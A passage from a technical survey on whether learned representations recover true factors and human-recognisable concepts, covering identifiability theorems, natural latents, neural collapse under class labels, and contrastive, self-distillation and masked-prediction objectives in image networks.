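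The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible g, so there could still be one that works for the images people actually have. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a learner could exploit. The learner would need an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the solutions it prefers would have to be the true ones for that data.

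Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time had a suitable bias. These methods were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuild it from them. The team trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of each method's main penalty, 50 random seeds and seven collections of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Settings that scored well on one collection did little better than a random choice on another, matching or beating it 59.3% of the time. No score computed without labels reliably identified the good runs. The methods are old and the images simple, so these percentages may not hold for current encoders, but the theorem still applies.

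### Labels and pairs that restore uniqueness

The theorem assumes that the learner gets only images, so any information that distinguishes z from u can resolve the ambiguity. The most direct kind is a label for the factor itself. In the example, suppose the only ambiguity is a rotation, so that size is the product a · u for some unit vector a. If a label gives the heron at u = (1.41, 0) size 1, two directions for a remain possible, 45 degrees to either side of the first axis. A second label, size 2 at (2.12, −0.71), leaves only one. Real ambiguities also include spirals, and no fixed number of labels rules out all of them unless the learner also favours simple solutions. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, still suggests that supervision may be more effective than designing better biases.

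People can also supply pairs of images that share a factor, without naming the factor or giving its value. If two photographs show a heron of the same size in different light, one coordinate of z stays the same while both coordinates of u change. Training that favours representations in which paired images differ in few coordinates will therefore rule out u. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reviews several results that use paired images. These results typically assume that the factors are independent and that each has some chance of changing between the two images. Pairs are easier to obtain than labels, since two frames from the same video can form a pair, but something still has to guarantee that the images are related in the way the method assumes.

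### What contrastive training recovers

Contrastive training uses pairs too, usually altered copies of one image. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that it can recover the true factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, which is the second row of the table. Their assumptions are that:

- the factors lie on a unit sphere, and all points on it are equally likely;
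- the partner of an image with factors z has factors z̃ with density proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃), a cloud around z that gets tighter as κ grows;
- different factors never give the same image;
- the encoder can match this distribution, and it minimises the loss with an unlimited number of other images to push away.

The proof has three steps. With enough images to push away, the loss measures how far the encoder's similarity scores are from the true distribution of partners, so the two match when the loss is at its minimum. Then κ zᵀz̃ = h(z)ᵀh(z̃) for all pairs, where h = f ∘ g. A map of the sphere that preserves these products up to scale must be a rotation or reflection, which excludes the spirals but leaves the 45-degree rotation.

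The learner can recover each factor separately only if the pairs break that symmetry. In a second theorem, the factors fill a bounded region such as a box, and a partner's probability falls with a non-Euclidean distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. If the loss uses the same distance, the learner can only reorder, flip and rescale the factors. The earlier rotation is ruled out because it moves (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), which keeps the point's Euclidean distance from the origin the same but changes the summed distance from 2 to 1.41.

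Zimmermann and colleagues checked both results on simulated data with ten factors. In all twelve settings they tried for linear recovery, eleven of which broke the assumptions, a linear map of the learned vectors explained at least 98% of the variance in the true factors. But recovery dropped sharply once the factors of all the images were more tightly concentrated than those of a typical pair. Recovering individual factors depended more on the assumptions. The average correlation with the true factors was above 98% when the assumptions held. It fell to between 44% and 60% when the encoder's space was unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of pairs was unchanged by rotation, compared with 47% for the raw observations without an encoder.

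Ordinary photographs break one of these assumptions in an important way. Cropping and recolouring never turn a heron into a duck, so the species cannot vary between copies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues build this into their model. They divide the factors into content c, which both copies share, and style s, which may change. The factors don't have to be independent, and content may even influence style. The theorem does require that g is smooth and invertible, that the factors have positive density almost everywhere, that every style factor sometimes changes, and that the learner knows the number of content factors. The encoder minimises

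E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x̃ is the altered copy and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the vectors are. Any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies f(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. If its output depended on style, some alterations would move the vector and raise the first term. If it dropped part of the content, the vectors would be less spread out than they could be.

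This is the last row of the table. The encoder keeps all the content and none of the style, but it may mix species, age and pose in any invertible way. In simulations with five content and five style factors, the learned vectors explained 98–100% of the variance in content. They explained 6–7% of the variance in style when all the factors were independent, 37% when factors were correlated within each group, and 80% when style also depended on content and could therefore be partly predicted from it.

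A second experiment used computer-generated scenes containing one of seven objects. When the alteration was a small crop, the learned vectors captured the background colour perfectly, but a linear classifier identified the object only 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The object is the same in both crops, so its class should count as content. Apparently the encoder could match the crops by background colour alone. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the classifier reached 100%. The theorem applies to an encoder that has reached the minimum, and a trained one can fall well short. When it does, the choice of alterations influences which content it learns.

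### What class labels recover

Reizinger and colleagues prove that class labels can identify the factors up to a linear map, even though the labels name groups rather than factors. They again assume that the vector of factors, z, lies on a sphere. Each class c has a central vector v_c, and the factors of its images have density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). The theorem also requires that different values of z never give the same image, and that there are enough classes whose central vectors point in sufficiently varied directions.

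The reason is easiest to see when all classes are equally common. The best possible classifier gives each class its true probability, so for any two classes c and c′

log p(c|x) − log p(c′|x) = κ(v_c − v_c′) · z.

The network computes the same quantity from its vector f(x) as β(w_c − w_c′) · f(x), where the w's are its last-layer weights and β is a constant. At the minimum of the loss, the two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. With d factors and at least d + 1 classes in varied directions, these equations imply that f(x) is a linear function of z. A network trained only on species names would then also encode unlabelled factors such as size and pose as directions. The names don't need to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for training in which each image is its own class, if the images still cluster as assumed.

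The result depends heavily on clustering, so it matters how sensitive it is to the shape of the clusters. In simulations with class labels, five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned vectors explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. With 20 factors this fell to 82.1%, and with much tighter clusters to 65.5%. The second drop probably occurs because tight clusters hardly overlap. A classifier can then assign almost all the probability to one class for every input, and encoding the differences within a class would barely improve its predictions.

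Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks on real and computer-generated images. Networks trained to recognise cars encoded the camera's elevation, although the labels did not include it. Linear predictions from the networks correlated with the true elevation at 0.78 for one architecture and 0.87 for another, compared with 0.15 for predictions from raw pixels. On pictures of simple shapes, however, position was already easy to predict from the pixels (0.92), so the trained network's correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence. For ImageNet photographs, the test used annotators' yes-or-no judgements about properties such as texture and brightness. Linear classifiers could predict most of these from supervised networks, but some were also predictable from untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues concede that the annotated properties are probably not the true factors. Nobody knows the true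 factors for real photographs, so the theorem remains untested on them.

### Do distant parts of the world share small summaries?

All of these results need information from people, an assumption about how the data arose, or both. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, the world's structure favours some concepts over others. The argument has three premises: distant parts of the world affect each other only through small summaries, capable predictors learn those summaries, and human words refer to them. If all three are true, a capable learner trained without labels should form concepts that people can recognise.

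Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea of a summary a mathematical form. In their usage, a latent is a hidden variable in someone's model of the world, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it satisfies two conditions:

- mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
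- redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is the standard example. Measuring either of two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium gives a very precise value for the temperature, provided each region contains an enormous number of molecules. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in the other. Both conditions hold approximately, and the theorems allow for small errors.

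One objection to the first premise is that many parts of the world are related without any such summary. The heights of a father and his son are correlated, but no informative quantity can be determined exactly from either height alone. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a given distribution may have no natural latent, even an approximate one. In effect, they reply by considering larger parts. One roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, and so do the next 500. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two batches. This makes the premise more plausible for bulk properties of large systems than for relations between a few individuals.

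### Do capable predictors learn the summaries?

The second premise rests on a theorem with a short proof. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and some other variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, and by mediation they are independent given Λ. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, so it cannot vary once Λ is fixed, which means that Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, so knowing one batch's majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

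It follows that natural latents can be translated between learners. Suppose two learners assign the same probabilities to everything observable in X₁ and X₂, and each has a hidden variable that explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The first learner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if the first's is a natural latent. The "only if" part holds because the second learner might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the first learner's variable has to be a function of each.

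This is also the weak point of the second premise. The theorem guarantees that some function translates what the learner stores into the concept, but it doesn't show that the learner has formed the concept. For example, a learner that stores the position and speed of every molecule in one region of a gas satisfies the theorem, because the temperature is a function of what it stores. But this function could be very hard for a person to find, and the learner need not use temperature for anything.

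Wentworth and Lorell answer that a natural latent contains the least information of any variable that satisfies mediation. A system with limited capacity to pass information between parts of its computation should therefore tend to carry the natural latent and drop the rest. A natural latent also contains the most information of any variable that satisfies redundancy, so systems that must not rely on any single input should favour it too. The two writers present both expectations as intuitive, not as theorems. They also cite evidence that different networks have similar internal representations. This fits the premise, but the similarity could also come from similar data and architectures.

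### Do human words refer to the same summaries?

Wentworth and Lorell support the third premise by pointing out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples cannot single out one of all the possible groupings, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share some strong bias, but the bias could come from human biology or interests rather than from the structure of the world.

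Some words also seem to belong to one culture. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim describes the Korean concept *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only develops over time. She says she would have to tell her audience a great deal about Korean culture to explain it fully. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the translation theorem applies only to learners who agree about the same observations. *Jeong* might summarise patterns of behaviour that an outsider hasn't seen, and someone who lived among Koreans long enough could learn to recognise it. This reply saves the premise, but it makes the concepts a learner forms depend on its data, so a learner trained on one culture's text might lack another culture's concepts.

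The right grouping also depends on what people want to use it for. A clustering program may sort pet photographs into cats and dogs if asked for two groups, and into two breeds of each if asked for four. Both results are right, but they answer different questions. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groupings that support predictions about new cases and figure in laws of nature. A clustering is best treated as a hypothesis about natural kinds, because people chose the measurements, the measure of distance and often the number of groups, and many programs return groups even when the data contain none. Researchers can test that hypothesis with evidence not used to form the groups. For instance, cancer researchers who cluster tumours into subtypes check whether patients' survival times differ between groups.

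Natural latents may exist at several of these levels at once, over different sets of observations, so "dog" and "poodle" could each refer to a natural latent. People's purposes would then determine which natural latents get words. This is compatible with the third premise, but a learner could then form many natural concepts that no language has a word for.

### Would people recognise and rely on the result?

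Kim argues that machines already have concepts that people lack. Her main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. She and her colleagues searched its network for directions that were more active along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it helped teach a second network to choose similar moves in positions new to that network, a test that eliminated 96% of the candidates. They also required the direction to be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

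Chess grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and were tested on new ones. All of them improved, some significantly, although there were some concepts that none of them learned. Practice may explain some of the improvement. AlphaZero learned from wins and losses rather than by predicting unlabelled data, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. Still, it suggests that people can learn to recognise some unfamiliar machine concepts with effort and carefully chosen examples, so "recognisable" may have to mean "learnable by an expert".

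Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises a more practical doubt in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*. Many researchers hoped that AI systems trained without labels would discover human concepts precisely enough for people to state goals in terms of them. Christiano recommends against relying on this. Suppose a system learns to recognise scenes that contain humans. If it trains on people's labels, a more capable version should predict those labels better, including the mistakes. Researchers hoped an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes *really* contain humans, even where people would misjudge them. Christiano sees no good reason to assume this until researchers know more about unsupervised learning, and he is more concerned about concepts such as "good".

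This is advice about research strategy rather than a prediction. Christiano expected unsupervised learning to advance and future systems to learn the meaning of a new word quickly. He also described using unsupervised learning to build representations and then supervised training to draw useful behaviour from them, which is roughly how developers now make language models. The ability of these models to follow ordinary instructions is some evidence for the hope he doubted, but it is weaker evidence about cases that people cannot judge, because human feedback cannot directly correct a model there.

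### Whether the theorem and the hypothesis conflict

The impossibility theorem and the natural abstraction hypothesis are compatible because they assume different learners. The theorem assumes a learner that has no preferences and sees only the distribution of whole images, while the hypothesis assumes one that divides its observations into parts and looks for small variables that connect them. Locatello and colleagues explicitly allow for learners with such preferences.

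Both results can hold for the same data. Suppose we cut each photograph of the heron in half and can work out both the bird's size and the brightness of the light from either half. If the halves are otherwise unrelated, the pair (z₁, z₂) is a natural latent over them, and so is the rotated pair (u₁, u₂), because each pair determines the other. Natural latents are unique only up to an invertible function, so they identify size and brightness as a group, much as von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem identifies content. The impossibility theorem concerns the choice of coordinates within that group, which remains undetermined.

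Other parts of the picture could separate the two factors. Suppose the bird's outline and its shadow's outline both reveal its size but not the brightness, and are independent once the size is known. Size alone is then a natural latent over the two outlines, while u₁ is not, because neither outline determines it. The learner can use this to single out size, but only if it treats the outlines as separate parts. Even then, it can't tell which scale to measure size on. Unlabelled data alone don't supply the division into parts. People sometimes supply it, for example by designing an image encoder that cuts pictures into patches. Otherwise it has to come from the learner's own biases.

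## What class labels keep and what they discard

Someone who labels photographs "dog", "cat", "heron" or "truck" divides them into classes, and so decides which differences training will reward. Reizinger and colleagues proved that training on species names can also make size and pose readable as directions, but their theorem assumes that the classes overlap. In many datasets the classes hardly overlap, and a large network can fit every label. Researchers disagree about what then happens to differences within a class, such as those between two breeds of dog.

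### Why the loss ignores differences within a class

Like a linear probe, a classifier's last layer turns a vector h into class probabilities through scores w_c · h + b_c, one for each class c. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p(y), where y is the image's label. If a poodle and a beagle are both labeled "dog", a vector that gives a low loss for one gives the same low loss for the other, so the network doesn't lower its loss by giving them different vectors.

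It may even do worse if it separates them. Suppose training could place each vector anywhere, with a small penalty on its squared length. Let h̄ be the average of the vectors h₁, …, hₙ of all the dogs. Cross-entropy is a convex function of h, which means that the loss at the average is never higher than the average loss:

−log p(dog | h̄) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(dog | hᵢ).

With two classes, for example, the loss for a dog is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". If a poodle has m = 1 and a beagle has m = 3, their average loss is 0.18. If both have m = 2, it is 0.13. Replacing the vectors with their average also reduces the penalty on length, unless they were already equal. The best arrangement therefore puts all the dogs at a single point.

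Theorists call this setup the unconstrained features model. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu object in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) that it leaves out the images, so it can't show any effect the images have on the vectors. A real network has to compute h from pixels, and mapping every dog image to exactly the same point may be difficult or take a very long time.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how close real networks come to this arrangement. They trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image collections, with equally many images per class, and continued long after the networks had labelled nearly every training image correctly. In this late phase they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

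- the last-layer vectors of each class (the ones from which the network computes its scores) shrink towards their average;
- the class averages, measured from the average of all the images, approach equal lengths and equal angles;
- the weights w_c for each class line up with that class's average;
- the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

To measure the shrinking, Papyan and colleagues compared the variation within classes with the variation between them:

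(1/K) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, † marks a pseudo-inverse, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. On the training images, this quantity fell throughout training for all three network types on all seven collections.

The angle between the class averages follows from symmetry. Let m₁, …, m_K be the centred averages, scaled to length 1. They sum to zero, and if every pair has the same cosine, then

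0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_K‖² = K + K(K − 1) · cosine,

so the cosine is −1/(K − 1). This is the widest angle that K directions can all have with one another. For K = 4 the cosine is −1/3, an angle of about 109 degrees, and the averages are the corners of a tetrahedron:

| Class | Centred average, before dividing by √3 |
|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1, 1) |
| Cat | (1, −1, −1) |
| Heron | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Truck | (−1, −1, 1) |

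The dot product of "dog" and "cat", for example, is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Under complete collapse, every poodle and every beagle in the training set has the vector (1, 1, 1)/√3, so no probe on that layer can tell them apart. In this layer, the network has no concept of "poodle", but it has a concept of "dog" in three senses, as a grouping, a direction and a state that determines its answer.

Labelling the breeds separately would make K = 5 and every cosine −1/4. The average poodle would then be as far from the average beagle as from the average truck. Complete collapse therefore also removes information about which classes are more alike.

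### Shortcuts and compression

Collapse is different from learning a shortcut, which is a property that predicts the label in the training images but isn't what people meant by it. If every dog in the collection stood on grass, a network could label them all correctly by detecting grass. Its vectors for "dog" might or might not collapse, and the measure above would not show whether the network had relied on grass. Someone would have to test it on dogs indoors to find out.

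A network can also learn only the easiest of the genuine features of dogs. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that learns what most dogs have in common and skips the rarer features of each breed. Hong and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model in which every training image shows both the common feature and a breed feature. A network trained only on the labels "dog" and "cat" still makes mistakes on new images that lack the common feature, however long it trains within practical limits, while a network trained on breed labels classifies them correctly. They acknowledge that training only on these easy images exaggerates the effect. In their account the network never learns the breed features well, whereas collapse can also remove a distinction that the network has already learned.

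Compression means discarding information about the input, whatever the labels are. Shrinking a photograph compresses it but may leave the breed obvious. Collapse can preserve information, because a small difference can still be detectable. In the tetrahedron, any two class averages are 1.63 apart. Suppose that the average poodle and the average beagle are 0.02 apart and that individual dogs vary by only 0.002 around their breed's average. The dogs then look like a single point next to the other classes, but a probe could separate the breeds almost perfectly. Whether the breeds can still be told apart depends on the size of the gap between them relative to the variation within each one, which the standard measure of collapse doesn't show.

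### Coarse and fine labels on the same images

The most direct way to learn what labels contribute is to change them and keep the images the same. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet, an early image network, on the same 1.2 million photographs with different sets of labels. One version learned ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and another learned 127 broader classes made by merging the originals according to the WordNet hierarchy. They then fine-tuned each version, continuing its training on a new task.

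| Starting point | Detecting objects (PASCAL) | Recognising scenes (SUN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| Random weights | 41.3 | 35.7 |

The coarse labels gave about four fifths of the benefit of the fine ones. The PASCAL task has only 20 classes, so it may not need many fine distinctions, but the result was similar on SUN, which has 397. Huh and colleagues also tested whether the coarse version could tell fine classes apart. They gave each photograph the class of its nearest neighbour in one of the network's last layers, using only fine classes that had not been labels in the coarse version's training. Its accuracy was only about 15% lower than that of the version trained on all 1,000 classes. For example, a network that had learned a broad class for monkeys could often match one macaque with another.

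Hong and colleagues found a larger effect in a vision transformer, a later type of network. They trained it on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with labels from six levels of the same hierarchy, then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes.

| Number of classes in the first training | Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
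| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

Training on the standard ImageNet alone gave 77.91%, so pretraining on a collection about ten times as large did not help when the labels had 519 classes or fewer. This may differ from the 2016 result because the final task was to tell ImageNet's own 1,000 classes apart, which requires many of the distinctions that the coarse labels omit. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so these figures measure how useful each set of labels was as preparation, not exactly what the vectors contained beforehand.

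Finer labels help only up to a point. Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, using the same images in both stages and 11 broad groups as the final task. As the biological classes became finer, the error fell and then rose. Giving each photograph its own class did very badly, and random class numbers did worse than any other way of dividing the images. Random numbers carry as many bits as the same number of biological classes, so the benefit must come from how the labels group the images. Labels from a clustering program helped more when the program clustered each of the 11 groups separately than when it clustered all the photographs together and could mix the groups.

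### Class collapse in supervised contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training puts more direct pressure on differences within a class. The supervised variant that Luthra and colleagues analysed only avoids pushing two herons apart. The more common version also pulls them together. In the form used by Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, the loss for an image x is

−(1/|P|) Σ_{x⁺ in P} log [ s(x, x⁺) / ( s(x, x⁺) + Σ_{x⁻ in N} s(x, x⁻) ) ],

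where P contains the other images with the same label, N contains the images with different labels, and s(a, b) = exp(f(a) · f(b)/τ) for a constant τ. A poodle and a beagle are in each other's P, so training rewards the network for making their vectors the same. Researchers call the result class collapse. Chen and colleagues prove that if it is complete on the training images, then with enough data a simple classifier built on the vectors will almost never give the right breed a clearly higher probability than the wrong one.

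Chen and colleagues show that adding a term to the loss that pushes images of the same class apart isn't enough to separate subclasses, such as breeds of dog. If images of a poodle and a beagle exchange vectors, along with their altered copies, the loss stays exactly the same, so minimising it doesn't by itself group the images by breed. That requires something else, such as the choice of alterations or a second network that must rebuild each image. Chen and colleagues combined the added term with such a network, which raised accuracy on subclasses by an average of 11.1 points over ordinary supervised contrastive training across five datasets.

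In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues tracked how a network lost the distinctions between subclasses during training. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. One superclass contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves (*Grafit*, 2020). They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 20 superclasses and used linear probes to test whether its vectors separated the 100 classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, to around 80% for some classes, and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses did not drop.

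In a separate comparison, supervised contrastive training alone gave 26.11% accuracy on the 100 classes, and adding an unsupervised contrastive term raised this to 41.37%. Someone who always knew the superclass and guessed among its five classes would score 20%, so the network trained without the added term had kept very little beyond the superclass.

The loss alone does not explain this forgetting. Xue and colleagues analysed a linear model trained on cats and dogs, some of them fluffy. Every solution with the lowest possible loss maps all the training dogs to one point. Some of these solutions still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs in new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. They conjecture that this forgetting happens because training tends towards simple solutions of this kind.

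Training on very coarse labels can be worse for finding fine classes than training without labels. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports this result for training on only 11 coarse ImageNet classes. Combining the two kinds of training raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour had the right fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%.

### What survives collapse

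Yang and colleagues report the clearest evidence that a network can keep subclasses that its labels don't distinguish. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels showed neural collapse by the usual measures. The researchers then used a clustering program to split each pair's vectors into two groups, and used those groups as labels for a linear probe. On new images, the probe identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. Within the merged pairs they examined, the original classes remained visibly separate even after 1,000 passes through the data.

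Similar subclasses, such as two dog breeds, are harder to keep apart under a shared label than a dog and an aeroplane. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, the subclasses separated only partially. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. The fine structure also depended on the training settings and the type of network, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. The 93% result therefore shows that a shared label doesn't always erase differences, but it doesn't show that similar subclasses usually stay distinct.

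In the opposite experiment, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The vectors first formed ten clusters matching the visible classes, and later began to split into twenty. The images shaped the representation earlier in training than the labels did, so stopping early may preserve distinctions that the labels ignore.

Collapse on the training images may also not carry over to other images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not carry over to CIFAR-10's test images. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite, so the question remains open.

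### How the choice of loss affects later tasks

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet with different losses. Many losses gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy, but when the networks stayed fixed, their vectors were substantially less useful for new tasks. Networks that separated the classes more strongly did better on ImageNet and worse on other tasks. The choice of loss made little difference when all the layers were fine-tuned, and it clearly changed only the last few layers. These results fit the idea that labels remove useful distinctions mainly in the last layers, and that a network can recover them when further training adjusts all of its layers.

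This is good evidence that changing the loss mostly affects the last layers, and indirect evidence that earlier layers retain more of the information needed for a new task. They may not retain all of it, since *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites studies that observed collapse in intermediate layers too.

Other training choices have similar effects. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that several common ways of preventing overfitting raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the fixed vectors much worse for other tasks. It also found that networks trained first on ImageNet reached 89.0% on a collection of aircraft types, compared with 88.8% for networks without that training. The benefit was also marginal on a collection of 196 car models, although ImageNet contains more car photographs than that collection does. This may be because ImageNet sorts its cars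 into only 10 classes. But the networks without ImageNet training already did well, so there was little left to gain.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory supports the claim that collapse on training images can occur even when the analysis includes the images. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) studied a three-layer network that computes its vectors from the data. They prove that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the training vectors of each class lie close to their average. For well-separated data, the network can reach this state while also having a very low error on new images. But vectors close to their average can still separate two breeds, as in the example with a gap of 0.02.

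Work on training methods suggests that people can control how far collapse goes. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce full collapse, and that supervised contrastive training can bring networks closer to it. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives settings that preserve some variation within each class and reports better results on new tasks. These findings suggest that class labels push networks towards collapse but don't make the loss of fine concepts inevitable. They don't establish how much of the difference between two similar breeds survives in a large current classifier. Yang's and Xue's teams measured subclasses directly, but they did so in 2023, using small photographs and mostly ResNet-18.

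## Categories that form without labels

Training with class labels pushes a network to give all herons similar vectors. The targets in self-supervised training don't show that two photographs contain the same kind of bird, but many encoders trained this way still group images by kind. In a famous early case from 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to cat faces. Which groups form depends partly on the training objective, and the three common objectives reward different things.

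### Contrastive learning

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. The program takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, cropping, recolouring and blurring them at random. The encoder computes a vector h for each of the 2N copies, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a second vector z. For each copy i, the program then compares zᵢ with the z of every other copy. Only one of these, copy j, comes from the same image. The loss is

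ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ],

where sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity of zᵢ and zₖ and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that has to pick out i's partner. With 8,192 images in a batch, there are 16,382 wrong candidates.

Suppose a batch contains only a heron and a truck, and τ is 0.5. If one heron copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each truck copy, its loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to log 3, or 1.10, so giving every image the same vector is a poor solution. The loss falls when z encodes anything that distinguishes one image from the others and survives the alterations, including differences between individual herons. It rises when z encodes something the alterations change, because the two copies then get different vectors.

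After training, people discard the projection head and keep h, which retains much of the information that the loss removes from z. Chen and colleagues added rotations and noise to the training alterations, then trained classifiers to detect them from each vector. A classifier identified the rotation 25.6% of the time from z, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 67.6% of the time from h. For noise, accuracy was 59.6% from z and 99.5% from h, against 50% for guessing.

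### Self-distillation

The first DINO model, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, developed, learns without pushing different images apart. It uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives these and several small ones. Each network turns a crop into K scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a large crop x and a different crop x′ of the same image, the student's loss is

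H = −Σₖ P_teacher(x)ₖ · log P_student(x′)ₖ.

The K outputs work like classes that nobody has defined. Training directly adjusts only the student's parameters θₛ. The teacher's parameters θₜ are a slowly updated average of θₛ, θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1.

Both networks could reach a low loss by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts a running average over recent images, which stops one output from dominating. Sharpening divides the scores by a low temperature before the softmax, which stops the probabilities from becoming equal. For two outputs whose scores differ by 0.1, the student's temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while a teacher temperature of 0.04 gives 0.92 and 0.08. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, the networks gave every image the same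 output.

This objective rewards the network for encoding features that distinguish one picture from another and can be inferred from a small part of the picture. A crop of a heron's wing should produce the same output as a crop showing most of the bird. The objective discourages the network from encoding where the crop came from, how large it was, or how the program recoloured and blurred it. Without the small crops, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.8% to 67.9% in a test that classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours. Unlike SimCLR, DINO has no term that directly penalises similar outputs for photographs of two different herons.

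### Predicting missing parts

A masked autoencoder hides some patches of an image, computes vectors for the visible ones, and predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. Its loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Next-element prediction trains a model to predict each part of an input from the parts before it, in a fixed order, by minimising −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Language models do this with words. For an image, one can convert the picture into a grid of codes and then predict them one at a time.

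Both versions reward the network for encoding whatever helps to fill the gap, and neither requires two images, or two copies of one image, to have similar vectors. Colour helps, because grey feathers on a heron's neck make grey feathers on its wing more likely. Recognising the species from the head also helps the network predict the legs. Guessing details that can't be predicted from the visible part doesn't reduce the loss on average. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever surrounds it, the best prediction under squared error is 0.5. Large areas count for more than small ones, so a stretch of sky can affect the loss more than the bird's eye.

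### How alterations act as category rules

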